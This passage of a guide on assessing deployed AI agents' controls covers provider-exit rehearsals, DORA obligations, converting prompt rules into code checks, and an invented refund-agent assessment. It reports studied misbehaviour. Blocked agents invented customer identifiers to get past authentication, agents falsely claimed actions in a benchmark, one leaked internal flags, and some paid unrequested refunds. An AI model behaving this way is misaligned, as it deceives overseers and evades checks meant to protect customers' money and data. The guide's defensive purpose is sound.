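Contracts help most with commercial withdrawals. OpenAI chose to give Cursor the maximum notice in their contract, 76 days, but Cursor's customers weren't party to that contract. A company that buys a finished agent should ask its vendor to pass on any notice from the model provider within a day or two, to name the model it would switch to, and to get the company's consent before switching. Its contract with the vendor should also let it export its logs, prompts and settings while the service is down. If the vendor could be sold, the company needs to know whether the model provider could then cancel.

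No contract obliges a provider to defy its government, but deployers may be able to reduce the effects of an order that covers only some people. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig recommends that AI developers and their customers consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. Such checks would raise their own legal questions, and they wouldn't have helped in June, when the provider shut off the model for everyone.

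The company can't be sure that any of this works until it has tried it. In an exit rehearsal, it cuts off the provider deliberately:

1. Block the provider's addresses in a test environment, without warning the team that runs the agent.
2. Record what the harness does in the first few minutes, including any model it switches to.
3. Send the forbidden actions from the worst-output test, and note which controls still stop them.
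4. Have staff handle a day's typical work by the manual route, and compare their records with the database's log.
5. Repeat the exercise with only the monitoring model blocked.
6. Restore the provider, run the control tests again before returning to normal, and withdraw any emergency access.

The company should also rehearse long outages, since a manual route that works for an afternoon may collapse in its second week.

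### What DORA requires

Some of this preparation is a legal duty for financial companies in the EU. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other regulated financial companies. It defines ICT services broadly enough that a hosted model used on an ongoing basis would probably count, although it doesn't mention language models.

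DORA's exit requirements apply when a service supports a "critical or important" function, broadly one whose disruption would materially harm the company's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. An agent that approves payments is more likely to support such a function than one that tidies contact details. A bank needs an exit strategy for these functions even if its supplier isn't one of those that EU authorities designate as critical and oversee directly.

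Under Article 28, the strategy must cover the supplier's failure, a decline in quality, a disruption of the service and the end of the contract. The company must be able to leave without disrupting its business, limiting its regulatory compliance, or harming the continuity and quality of its services to clients. It must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house.

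Article 30 requires the contract to include termination rights with minimum notice periods and the return of the company's data in an accessible format. For critical or important functions, the contract must also include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

The transition period would have helped a bank in Windsurf's position. It would have helped little on 12 June 2026, because US law prevented Anthropic from continuing the service. Under such a government order, the bank would have had to depend on its tested alternative. The requirement to leave a provider without limiting regulatory compliance is the part of DORA closest to the removal test. If a bank's payment agent switches models within a minute but loses its fraud check, the bank has kept the service running but may still have failed that requirement.

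### Is a second provider worth it?

A second provider costs money even if the company never uses it, and the company also has to test the second model. If 12 of the support agent's controls depend on the model and the company runs 300 cases on each, every change to the prompt takes 3,600 runs with one model and 7,200 with two. A rewording that fixes a problem with one model may cause a problem with the other, so the company may need two prompts and somebody to keep them consistent. The second provider also receives customer data, which gives attackers another place to look for it. Most agents rely on one of three model families, so a fallback bought from a different vendor may run on the same model that was withdrawn.

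A company doesn't need a second provider for every agent. Tidying customer records can wait 19 days, so the company can let that agent stop, provided it has checked for unfinished work. Refunds can't wait that long, but if there are only 40 a day, two trained employees can pay them through the existing tool. An older model from the same provider is a cheaper fallback than a new supplier and would have been enough in June 2026, but it wouldn't help if the provider had a general outage or ended the contract.

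The case for a second provider is strongest where a stoppage would cause serious harm and people couldn't do the work fast enough. Even then, the fallback doesn't need to do everything. If it can only answer questions and pay refunds of up to £20, and can't delete or merge records, perhaps three of the 12 controls still depend on its model. Testing those three takes 900 runs instead of 3,600.

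## Which controls can be moved out of the model?

Once a company moves a control from the prompt into code, it no longer has to test the whole control for every new model or fallback. Some security specialists and researchers want every control outside the model, while others argue that the model's own reasoning can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

### "The model is never the control"

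Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes this sentence from guidance for companies that run or build agents. The guidance is by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Eric Johnson of the security training organisation SANS, and three AWS security specialists. Rittenhouse's AWS post *Agentic security* identifies the original as a chapter in SANS's 2026 Cloud Security Exchange eBook.

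One of their examples is an agent whose system prompt tells it to show users only the records they are cleared to see. Anyone who persuades the model to ignore that instruction will see other records too. They would have the software apply the user's permissions when it retrieves records, so the model never receives any that the user isn't cleared to see. They also want a policy engine to deny every tool call that no rule allows, and a person to decide on high-impact actions however confident the agent is.

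AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* argues that a developer can tell a model to respect a boundary, but the model can't reliably enforce it. AWS uses classifiers alongside fixed limits, and it expects that specialised agents might replace some of those limits if years of evaluation support the change. Other limits would stay for the foreseeable future because some actions have unacceptable consequences.

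AWS sells the kind of policy engine and monitoring tools it recommends, and it sponsored a session on the subject at the event, according to SANS Institute. AWS's argument is still consistent with the Replit and OpenClaw incidents.

### The case for rules inside the model's reasoning

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view. It starts from research suggesting that employees follow rules more reliably when they accept them than when they only fear getting caught. An employee who understands a rule's purpose can also apply it to situations its author didn't foresee. The paper argues that a code check can't do this, but a language model can read a rule and the reason for it, then work out whether the rule covers a new case.

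In this design, the model pauses before each consequential action, states what it intends to do and compares this with the rules in its context. It then chooses to proceed, correct itself or escalate to a person, and its reasoning goes into a log. Although software selects the relevant rules and adds them to the system prompt, the control is still model-enforced, because the model can proceed without approval from anything outside it.

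Bandara and colleagues tested the design on a supply-chain system for supermarkets. They ran four scenarios ten times each with varied wording, and the model made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs. With so few runs, the true error rate could be from about 0.6% to 17% (95% confidence interval). The extra reasoning added an average of 0.65 seconds per action.

| Scenario | Rule already in the prompt | Correct | Code that could enforce it |
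|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve sales data | This agent may only read data | 10/10 | A read-only credential |
| Submit a $45,000 order | Orders above $10,000 need human approval | 9/10 | Compare the amount with 10,000 |
| Contact an unlisted supplier | Contact only suppliers in the registry | 9/10 | Look up the supplier in the registry |
| Replace a supplier during a disruption | A person reviews every replacement during a disruption | 10/10 | Hold replacements while the disruption flag is on |

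None of these scenarios tests the main claim, because a stated rule settles each one. The rule that limits contact to suppliers in the registry covers the third scenario, although Bandara and colleagues present it as a case the rules didn't explicitly cover, since none named that supplier. They also conclude, without testing the two against each other, that rules inside the model's reasoning produce more consistent compliance than external enforcement. One of the two errors was on the $45,000 order, which code could have checked just by comparing two numbers.

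They acknowledge several of these weaknesses. Models read the rules afresh in each session and don't internalise them as people do, which weakens the analogy with employees. An attacker's text could also persuade the model that a forbidden action is allowed. They recommend adding a deterministic layer for applications that need certainty.

Their argument could still be right about cases they didn't test. Denying actions by default stops unforeseen kinds of action, but not unforeseen misuse of a permitted one. Suppose an agent is about to merge two customer records that share a surname, an initial, a date of birth and an address, and a note in one of them mentions a twin sister. Code that compares the four fields would allow the merge, while a model that reads the note might not. A proper test would run many such cases with code checks alone, model reasoning alone and both together, and would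 count the harmless work each one stopped. A deployer can use both, because a code check can run after the model has finished reasoning.

### How many rules fit in code

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of an agent's rules could be enforced by checks in ordinary code, which it calls symbolic guardrails.

Hong and colleagues first had to find written rules. Of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, 61% gave the agent no rules, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". Five set checkable rules for everything the agent did, and all five tested agents with a narrow job. They chose two of these five, an airline service agent (τ²-Bench) and an in-car voice assistant (CAR-bench), and treated each sentence of each benchmark's policy as a possible rule.

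They added a third benchmark, MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. The benchmark had no safety policy, so they had AI models write one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 rules from a prompt that didn't mention enforcement. An automated hazard analysis suggested 5,138 more, which they sampled, merged and split until 38 remained. They then removed any sentence in the three policies that wasn't a rule the agent could follow.

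| Policy | Rules | Enforceable in code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable rules, 88 need only simple measures, such as checking a tool's inputs or having the software ask the user for confirmation.

The 74% covers narrow agents whose rules somebody had already written down precisely, not agents in general, and the researchers judged for themselves what code could enforce. Some of these checks also need expert knowledge. The researchers left out ten of the medical checks because they weren't qualified to specify details such as the right dosage units.

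They then ran the agents with and without the checks, keeping the full policy in the prompt both times.

| Test | Tasks | Tasks that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Task success, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36%, 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68%, 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59%, 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59%, 67% |

With the checks on, violations fell to zero because the checks reject exactly the actions that count as violations. Task success is a more informative measure, and it rose in all four tests, although chance could explain both airline results. Hong and colleagues suggest that a rejected call helps the model because the error message identifies the broken rule, so the model can try something permitted.

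At least one check was weaker than it looked. To cancel a ticket, the agent had to supply a user ID, which the software compared with the ticket owner's. But the model filled in that ID. If it entered the owner's ID when a stranger asked to cancel, the check would pass and the test would record no violation.

### What hard enforcement costs

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a much worse result from one of them. On τ-Bench, the predecessor of the airline benchmark, an enforcement system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, a loss of useful work that the study calls the "verifier tax". When the system blocked them, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get past authentication and kept trying new ones.

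The difference may come partly from the models. The verifier-tax study used two small open-weight models, while Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-5. With checks on, their agents completed 48% to 72% of tasks without breaking an enforced rule. This measure is roughly comparable to the one behind the figure of under 5%.

What happens after a control blocks a call may also matter. Agent-C, another system in the review, makes the model generate a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

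The comparative evidence is too weak to settle the question. Dantas and colleagues graded the certainty of nine main claims in the field and gave seven the lowest rating, meaning further studies are likely to find substantially different figures. The seven include the verifier tax and the claim that runtime enforcement achieves full compliance. They compared six enforcement systems, and only one has a reported figure for the delay it adds. They also found no study that ran the same tasks with hard blocking and with a system that only warns of likely violations. A company therefore has to measure how enforcement affects its own work.

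### Converting one rule

The support agent's refund limit shows how conversion works. Suppose the system prompt includes the instruction "Never refund a customer more than £100 without a manager's agreement." The existing code limits each refund to £100, not the customer's total, so it doesn't stop the agent from refunding the same customer fifty times.

The owner of the policy first has to settle what the sentence means, because a developer who guessed would be making company policy. The sentence doesn't specify whether the £100 is a total, what period it covers or what exactly the manager approves. The owner decides that the £100 is a total over any 30 days, that exactly £100 is allowed, and that a manager must approve a particular amount for a particular order.

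Next, the developer lists every fact the check needs and finds a source for it that the model can't alter.

| Fact | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Order number | The model proposes it; the order database confirms that it exists |
| Amount | Whole number of pence, above zero | The model proposes it |
| Customer | Customer number | The order database, using the order number |
| Refunds in the last 30 days | Whole number of pence, zero or more | The payment ledger |
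| Approval | Manager, order, amount, expiry time, used or unused | The approval system, which managers sign in to themselves |

The model may propose what to pay, but doesn't supply the facts that justify the payment. The customer number comes from the order, which avoids the weakness in the airline check.

The types matter as well. If the software accepted negative amounts, the agent could enter a refund of minus £5,000 and then issue an extra £5,000 of real refunds.

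The developer can now write the condition. The payment service pays only if one of these is true:

- refunds in the last 30 days + amount ≤ 10,000 pence
- an unused, unexpired manager's approval exists for this order and this amount

The check belongs in the payment service, so that it also applies to the general payments tool. The service must also reserve the amount in the ledger as part of the same step. Otherwise it could check two simultaneous refunds against the same old total and approve both.

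When the service refuses a payment, it should return a useful message, such as "This customer has £30 left this month; a manager can approve more." If it can't reach the ledger, it should hold the refund.

Finally, the assessor tests the condition. In each test below, the customer has already received £70 in the last 30 days.

| Proposed refund | Result |
|---|---|
| £30 | Paid |
| £30.01 | Refused |
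| £50, with the note "manager approved" | Refused, because the service ignores notes |
| £50, with a manager's approval for that order and amount | Paid |
| A second £50 on the same approval | Refused |
| Two refunds of £30 at the same moment | One paid, one refused |

Replaying last month's refunds through the new check, without blocking anything, shows how much legitimate work it would have stopped.

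A model can draft such a condition, but a person should review it and run the tests, because code that runs without errors can still enforce the wrong rule. On a benchmark cited by Dantas and colleagues, GPT-4o's translations of planning problems into a formal language were valid code 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. Planning problems are harder to translate than a refund limit, so that error rate may not apply to one.

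Sometimes other organisations hold the facts, and the payment service can't look them up. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that each source use a secret key to sign its fact, together with an expiry time and a code for that one request. The agent can then carry the evidence but can't forge it or reuse it for another action. The extra work is easier to justify for medical prescriptions than for £20 refunds.

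Hong and colleagues leave open whether to keep the original sentence in the prompt. Removing it shortens the prompt, which may help the model follow the remaining instructions, but keeping it may help the model propose an acceptable refund on its first attempt.

### Where conversion fails

Hong and colleagues found four kinds of rule that their checks couldn't enforce:

- rules about tone or manner, such as staying neutral
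- rules against making up information
- rules about the order of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details
- rules that need common sense, such as offering compensation only if the customer "explicitly asks for it"

Developers can sometimes replace such a rule with one that code can enforce. They could control the order of a conversation by splitting the work between two agents and starting the second only when the first has finished. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". This rule is precise, but it would also block compensation for a customer who wrote "I'd like my money back, please". The company has to decide whether the new rule is close enough to the old one.

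Rules about relevance and intent have a similar problem. "Share only what the customer needs" depends on what the customer is trying to do. Code can limit the agent to reading that customer's records and sending email only to the address on file, but it can't determine which of the permitted details are relevant.

Harm can also depend on facts outside the system. Sending a customer's new address to a courier is routine, but sending it to a violent former partner could be disastrous, and the tool call may look the same. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that his design can't stop an agent from taking a permitted action for a bad reason, or from splitting a harmful goal into permitted steps. The design also can't detect a false record if the trusted source has signed it.

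### Deciding which rules to convert

Whether to move a control out of the model depends on how severe one failure could be, whether anyone could reverse it, how precisely the company can state the rule, and how much harm blocking legitimate work would do.

| One failure would be | The rule can be precise | The rule can't be precise |
|---|---|---|
| Severe or irreversible | Code blocks the action; a person handles exceptions | A person approves each action through the harness, or the agent loses the tool |
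| Limited and reversible, and wrong blocks are cheap | Code blocks the action | The model decides, within limits set in code |
| Limited and reversible, but wrong blocks are costly | Code allows the action and flags it for review | The model decides, within limits set in code |

No standard defines "severe", so the company has to set its own threshold, such as any loss above £1,000 or any disclosure of medical data. The company should compare the worst action the tools allow against that threshold, as in the worst-output test.

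Dantas and colleagues suggest combining early warnings with hard blocks for severe violations that software can identify with high certainty. The table also includes hard blocks for minor violations that are easy to check, since almost all the enforceable rules in the study by Hong and colleagues needed only simple checks.

The refund rule belongs in the top row because the general payments tool could send £5,000 that the company might never recover. Suppose the agent handles 12,000 refunds a month and the replay shows that the new check would wrongly stop 1% of them. If each of those 120 refunds takes a manager five minutes to approve, managers would spend ten hours a month on them. At 10%, they would spend 100 hours and would probably start approving refunds without reading them. The company could then raise the limit or let more staff approve small amounts, without removing the check.

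### Rules that stay with the model

When a rule has to stay with the model, the deployer can still use code to limit the damage from a failure. If the agent can merge at most 20 records an hour and staff review the merges once a day, up to 480 wrong merges could build up before anyone notices. An alarm that goes off within an hour would cut that to about 20. The merge tool can keep both original records for 30 days so that staff can undo a mistake. Code can also delay outgoing emails by ten minutes.

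Violations of these rules take more effort to detect because there may be no rejected call to count. Suppose the agent writes 400 messages a day, 1% of them disclose something irrelevant, and an employee reads 20 chosen at random. The employee has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of finding at least one bad message on a given day, so finding the first would take five or six days on average. A second model can read all 400, but it may miss some of the same cases as the agent's model. Complaints and reversed merges are also useful signals.

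The AWS and SANS guidance recommends circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent when it passes a threshold. It also advises collecting data on at least 30 days of normal behaviour before tuning detection rules. As Help Net Security points out, the riskiest agents are running during that month, so the deployer should start with tighter limits and relax them later.

A rule left to the model needs testing more often than the refund check does, including with new cases between updates. Those cases should include situations that no rule mentions, such as the note about the twin sister. The pause for reasoning that Bandara and colleagues propose may help here and adds little overhead, but the deployer should test the agent with and without it.

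AWS recommends recording what the agent proposed, what a person decided and what happened afterwards, and then giving the agent more freedom one type of operation at a time. The agent's record on merges is no reason to let it send emails unsupervised. The company should also be ready to withdraw that freedom. If a new version of the model starts to miss notes like the one about the twin, staff can go back to approving every merge while the agent keeps answering questions on its own.

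## What does a finished assessment look like?

A finished assessment consists of the register, the results of the three tests and a short report that managers can act on. The example in this section, including its test results, is invented. A retailer runs an agent that chats with logged-in customers, looks up their orders and pays refunds. It receives about 2,000 refund requests a month, about 300 of them for more than $200. Company policy requires a manager to approve any refund above $200.

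### The register

The assessor found 12 controls. This table shortens each entry to the rule, the enforcer and the main evidence.

| No. | Control | Enforcer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Never refund more than $200 without a manager's approval" in the prompt | Agent's model | 300 test requests sampled from the logs, no breach |
| 2 | "Never reveal another customer's details" in the prompt | Agent's model | 100 test requests, no disclosure |
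| 3 | Provider's trained refusals | Agent's model | Refused 47 of 50 openly fraudulent requests |
| 4 | Provider's classifier for prohibited content | Second model | Let through all 50 of those requests |
| 5 | Retailer's classifier, on another provider's model, for replies that contain other customers' data | Second model | Missed 6 of 100 planted disclosures |
| 6 | Manager's approval above $200 | A manager, if the agent asks | Payment system paid a $450 test refund without approval |
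| 7 | Weekly review of the agent's reasons for refunds | Team leader, reading text the agent writes | Caught 2 of 10 planted false reasons |
| 8 | $500 limit per refund | Payment system | Paid $500, rejected $500.01 |
| 9 | Credentials limited to the logged-in customer's records | Database | Rejected requests for another customer's order |
| 10 | Log of tool calls | Gateway | Recorded all 40 test calls, including rejected ones |
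| 11 | Limit of 20 refunds an hour | Payment system | Rejected the 21st |
| 12 | Revocation of the agent's credentials | Payment system and database, once staff act | Took 14 minutes in a drill |

The retailer had listed controls 6 and 7 as human-enforced. But the approval in control 6 happens only if the agent requests it, so the assessor reclassified that control as model-enforced. The weekly review in control 7 takes place whatever the agent does, so it stays human-enforced, though the assessor noted that the reviewer relies on the agent's own account.

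That account is weak evidence. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, ran 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks in simulated business systems. The most common violation was a false claim about an action or a record, which occurred in 290 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer and at least once with every model. The tasks were designed to provoke violations, so the rate in ordinary work may be lower. Even so, the reviewer should start from the payment records and treat the agent's reasons as claims to check.

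Financial auditors have also had trouble with reviews like this. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) lists the testing of management reviews and system-generated reports among the areas where the board's inspectors frequently found significant deficiencies.

The assessor also checked details of the code-enforced controls. The hourly limit counts refunds across all the agent's conversations. If it counted them separately for each credential, every customer's conversation would have its own allowance of 20. The limit also applies to any 60-minute period. A counter that reset on the hour would allow 40 refunds within a few minutes, half just before the reset and half just after. For control 9, the website's login determines which customer's records the credential can reach, so the model can't reach another customer's records by naming that customer.

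### Applying the three tests

The last two columns show the removal test's results for two possible responses to losing the provider. If the agent stops, the retailer only has to check for unfinished refunds.

| Control | Worst-output test | What to retest for a new model version | If staff take over | If another provider's model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. $200 ceiling in the prompt | Fails | Whole control | Gone | Untested |
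| 2. Data instruction | Fails | Whole control | Gone | Untested |
| 3. Trained refusals | Fails | Whole control | Gone | Different refusals, untested |
| 4. Provider's classifier | Doesn't stop improper refunds | Miss rate | Gone | Gone, unless the new provider has one |
| 5. Retailer's classifier | Misses about 6% | Miss rate on the new model's replies | Doesn't check staff's replies | Survives, miss rate untested |
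| 6. Approval on request | Fails | Whole control | Depends on staff asking | Untested |
| 7. Weekly review | Misses about 80% | Reviewer's catch rate | No agent reasons to read | Untested |
| 8. $500 limit | Holds | Routes around it | Staff accounts allow $2,000 | Survives |
| 9. Customer-scoped credentials | Holds | Routes around it | Staff can see every customer | Survives |
| 10. Gateway log | Holds | Routes around it | Misses staff's work | Survives |
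| 11. Hourly limit | Holds | Routes around it | Doesn't cover staff | Survives |
| 12. Revocation | Holds, after someone notices | Routes around it | Doesn't affect staff accounts | Survives |

The five code-enforced controls pass the worst-output test and still work after a change of provider. But none of the 12 controls works as before if staff take over the refunds through their own accounts. The retailer therefore needs separate limits for staff before it can treat manual refunds as a safe fallback.

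The replacement test has to produce a result for each control, because a new model can be better at one kind of work and worse at another. In the benchmark by Sadon and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs on refunds and order support, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 12. On tasks with confidential fields and planted documents, Astra had violations in 12 of 36 runs and Opus in three. A retailer that switched from Opus to Astra might get more honest replies about refunds but more disclosures of confidential data. The benchmark blocked every change to the company's records, so these violations mostly concern what the agents wrote to people and are weak evidence of which refunds they would pay.

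### Rating each outcome

The assessor next takes one outcome at a time and asks which controls would still protect it under the worst-output test.

| Outcome | Protection that remains | Worst case | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund above $500 | Control 8 | None found | Low |
| No refund above $200 without a manager's approval | None between $200 and $500 | $10,000 an hour | High |
| Refunds go back to whoever paid | None | The same money goes to a thief | High |
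| No run of improper refunds of up to $200 | Controls 11 and 12 limit the loss | $4,000 an hour | Medium |
| Other customers' data stays private | Control 9 | None found | Low |
| Staff's internal notes stay private | None | The customer reads the notes about them | Medium |
| Staff can reconstruct what the agent did | Control 10, in part | No record of who approved a refund | Medium |

Before testing began, the retailer's finance director defined "high" as any loss above $5,000 in an hour. The PCAOB bases the size of a possible error on the amounts and the volume of transactions exposed, and doesn't require auditors to quantify its probability.

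**Refunds between $200 and $500.** Controls 1, 3 and 6 are model-enforced, so the test assumes they fail. Control 7 comes up to a week later and relies on the agent's reasons, while the two classifiers don't check refund amounts. That leaves the payment system, which accepts 20 refunds an hour of up to $500 each:

20 × $500 = $10,000 an hour

Revoking the credentials may not reduce the first hour's loss, because the agent could pay all 20 refunds within a minute and the drill took 14 minutes. If the problem began at 10 pm and nobody noticed until 8 am, the loss could reach $100,000.

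*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar case. A user demanded an immediate $1,200 refund, which the agent should have passed to someone with more authority. The researchers ran the request ten times on each of six models. With no limit in the software and only hints in the tool descriptions, the agents paid a refund in 54 of 60 runs. With a $500 limit outside the model, no larger refund went through, but the model still decided what to pay within it, and in nine runs the agents paid $500 that nobody had asked for.

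The researchers work for the company that sells the system, and they tested a simulation of it. Only one of the 60 runs included an attempt to exceed the limit, so the perfect result is stronger evidence about the rule's design than about its performance under attack.

**An approval token.** The retailer can close the gap by having the payment system reject any refund above $200 unless it comes with an approval token. The approval system issues this token when a manager approves a specific order and amount. Without a token, the most the agent can pay is:

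20 × $200 = $4,000 an hour

This cuts the hourly exposure by 60% and the ten-hour overnight loss from $100,000 to $40,000. The change follows the conversion procedure described earlier, with one more test. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) warn in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent that retries or restarts after a crash can use one approval several times, even if each token works only once, because the system issues it a new token each time. The approval system therefore has to count the payments made under each approval. To test this, the assessor approves one refund, stops the harness just after the payment, restarts it and checks that no second payment goes out.

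The evidence suggests that a rule like this needn't stop much legitimate work. Stettler and colleagues also tested a policy that required the agent to offer two alternatives before paying a refund. Without enforcement, an agent with ordinary access to all its tools paid too early in 9 of 30 runs and completed the whole task correctly in 20. With a check in the gateway, it never paid early and completed the task correctly in 27. With their own product, enforcement also ended early refunds, but correct completions fell from 25 to 24. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a larger set of 114 retail and 50 airline tasks and found that enforcement preserved task success in runs where agents broke the rules.

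None of the 12 controls covers where a refund is sent, so the assessor found this gap only by starting from the outcome. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a scripted customer who tries to get a refund sent to an account other than the one used to pay. The system prompt forbade this, but agents, including one built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, still broke the rule. When software outside the model checked the payment method, the agent refused the refund and passed the case to a person.

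*LedgerAgent* (2026) shows how such a check can reject an action without ending the task. The check compares the proposed refund destination with the order's payment history, rejects a mismatch and gives the model the reason. In the paper's example, the agent explains the rule, the customer accepts a refund to the original gift card, and the second attempt succeeds.

**Internal notes.** The customer-scoped credentials stop the agent from reading other customers' data, but they let it read staff notes about the customer it is chatting with. In an example from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent reminded itself not to reveal internal flags, then told the customer about concerns over their past refunds. The retailer can remove the notes from the records the agent receives.

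### What the clean test shows

The 300 test requests for control 1 produced no breach of the $200 ceiling. By the calculation explained earlier, the 95% upper bound on the breach rate is about 1%. With 2,000 monthly requests, this result is consistent with an average of up to about 20 breaches a month, which would cost about $10,000 at $500 each.

The assessor could have learned more from the same number of runs by testing only requests for more than $200. Because the sample matched ordinary traffic, only about 45 of the 300 requests were that large, and the others gave the model little opportunity to breach the ceiling. If all 300 had been, the 1% bound would apply to the 300 such requests the retailer receives each month, and a test with no breaches would be compatible with at most about three breaches a month. Neither figure covers customers who are trying to trick the agent.

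### The assessment report

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets standards for auditors who work inside organisations. IIA's *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services* explains that a report must state an overall conclusion about the controls. A rating scale such as "satisfactory", "needs improvement" and "unsatisfactory" is optional. One serious finding can outweigh several minor ones, so the assessor shouldn't average the ratings. The refund agent's report begins:

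> **The agent's controls are unsatisfactory overall.** On 4 December 2026, the agent could pay up to $10,000 an hour in refunds to any account without a manager's approval. The controls on refunds above $500 and on access to other customers' data worked on every route tested. These results apply to the configuration and model version in the register. Other weaknesses may exist, and later changes may make the controls inadequate.

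The last sentence follows financial audit practice. The PCAOB tells auditors not to report that they found no lesser deficiencies, because an audit isn't designed to find them all. It also requires reports to warn that controls may become inadequate as conditions change. The first sentence combines two findings because the PCAOB expects auditors to consider whether deficiencies affecting the same account are more serious together. Here, the missing approval allows the money to be sent, and the missing destination check allows it to go to a thief.

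The retailer's findings follow the report template in a presentation from IIA (2026), which links findings, impact and action plans. A real report would also name each owner.

| Finding | Effect | Action | Owner and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: the payment system pays $200 to $500 without approval | Up to $10,000 an hour | Lower the agent's limit to $200 today; add approval tokens, then restore the $500 limit | Head of payments; tokens by 18 December |
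| High: the payment system accepts any destination | A thief can collect refunds | Accept only the order's original payment method or the customer's existing gift card | Head of payments, 18 December |
| Medium: the agent can read internal notes | It may disclose them to the customer | Remove the notes from the agent's access | Head of customer data, 11 December |
| Medium: the weekly review relies on the agent's reasons, and the log omits approvals | Staff may miss improper refunds | Log each approval's number; compare payments with approvals | Financial controller, 15 January |
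| Medium: reaching the hourly limit alerts nobody | Losses can continue overnight | Alert the person on call at 12 refunds an hour | Head of support, 11 December |

The first action includes a temporary fix, which is to lower the existing limit from $500 to $200. This is a settings change, and it immediately cuts the agent's exposure to $4,000 an hour. Until the tokens are ready, staff have to issue refunds above $200 themselves, about ten a day.

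The fourth finding also affects what the retailer can learn after an incident. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that harness code record each action's time, its approval and how many times the agent has used that approval. They put faults into 120 scripted runs, including reused approvals and lost instructions. A log of tool calls was enough to identify the step that caused the fault in 16.7% of runs, while records that also covered approvals, memory and summaries were enough in 98.3%. They chose the faults with their own records in mind, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

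**Accepted risks.** The retailer accepts that the agent could pay up to $4,000 an hour in improper refunds of $200 or less, because it would take managers 85 hours a month to approve the 1,700 smaller requests at three minutes each. The retailer also accepts that the agent may sometimes tell a customer it has paid a refund when it hasn't. To limit the harm, the payment system sends its own confirmation email after each payment, and the agent's first message tells customers to rely on that email. The operations director signed both acceptances, which expire on 30 June 2027.

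The assessor may disagree with these decisions. If the chief auditor believes an accepted risk exceeds what the organisation is willing to bear, the IIA requires them to discuss it with senior management, and then with the board if senior management doesn't resolve it.

**Retest triggers.** The report also lists the events that make its results out of date.

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
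| The agent's model changes, or its daily tests raise an alarm | Controls 1 to 7, and routes around 8 to 12 |
| The retailer's classifier gets a new model | Control 5 |
| Someone edits the prompt or the tool descriptions | Controls 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 |
| The agent gets a new tool, or the payment system changes | Controls 8 and 11, approval tokens and refund destinations |
| Someone changes the agent's access rights or login process | Controls 9 and 12 |
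| A payment above $200 has no matching approval | Approval tokens, and every route to a payment |
| Monthly requests double, or the retailer starts selling much dearer goods | The exposure figures and accepted risks |
| Twelve months pass | Everything |

The model-name log and the prompt hash can reveal some of these events. An owner has to be told about the others, so the retailer adds a question about the refund agent to its approval form for payment-system changes.

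### Why a "percentage independent" is misleading

A manager may prefer one number to these tables. Five of the 12 controls are code-enforced, so the agent could be called "42% independent". The two classifiers could also count, since they don't run on the agent's model, and that would raise the figure to 58%.

Neither figure measures how much harm the agent can do. The retailer could raise the first score to 56% by deleting controls 1, 2 and 3, since five of the remaining nine would be code-enforced. It could raise the score to 65% by adding eight more code-enforced logs, but the agent could still pay $10,000 an hour. Moving the approval into the payment system cuts the hourly exposure by 60%, but the score rises only from 42% to 50% if the manager's decision counts as independent.

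Chemical engineers face a similar problem when they count a plant's safeguards. *LOPA*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes layer of protection analysis, a method that considers one cause and one consequence at a time. A safeguard counts only if it prevents that consequence, works independently of the initial fault and the other safeguards, and can be audited. Jin's *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* explains that the method otherwise gives the safeguard no credit for reducing the risk. The consultancy Primatech points out that a safeguard may qualify in one scenario but not another.

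The same is true of the refund agent. Its hourly limit reduces the loss from a run of bad refunds but doesn't protect privacy. The customer-scoped credentials protect other customers' data but don't limit refunds. The same model failure can defeat controls 1, 3 and 6, so they aren't three independent layers. If the board wants a single figure, the largest unapproved loss in an hour is more useful, along with the time it would take someone to notice.

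### What a small team can do in a day

Two people with a test environment can assess the most serious outcome in a day:

1. Choose the outcome that would cost the most if it went wrong, and list every tool that can affect it.
2. Copy each "never" and "always" from the prompt, and look for a setting or permission that enforces it.
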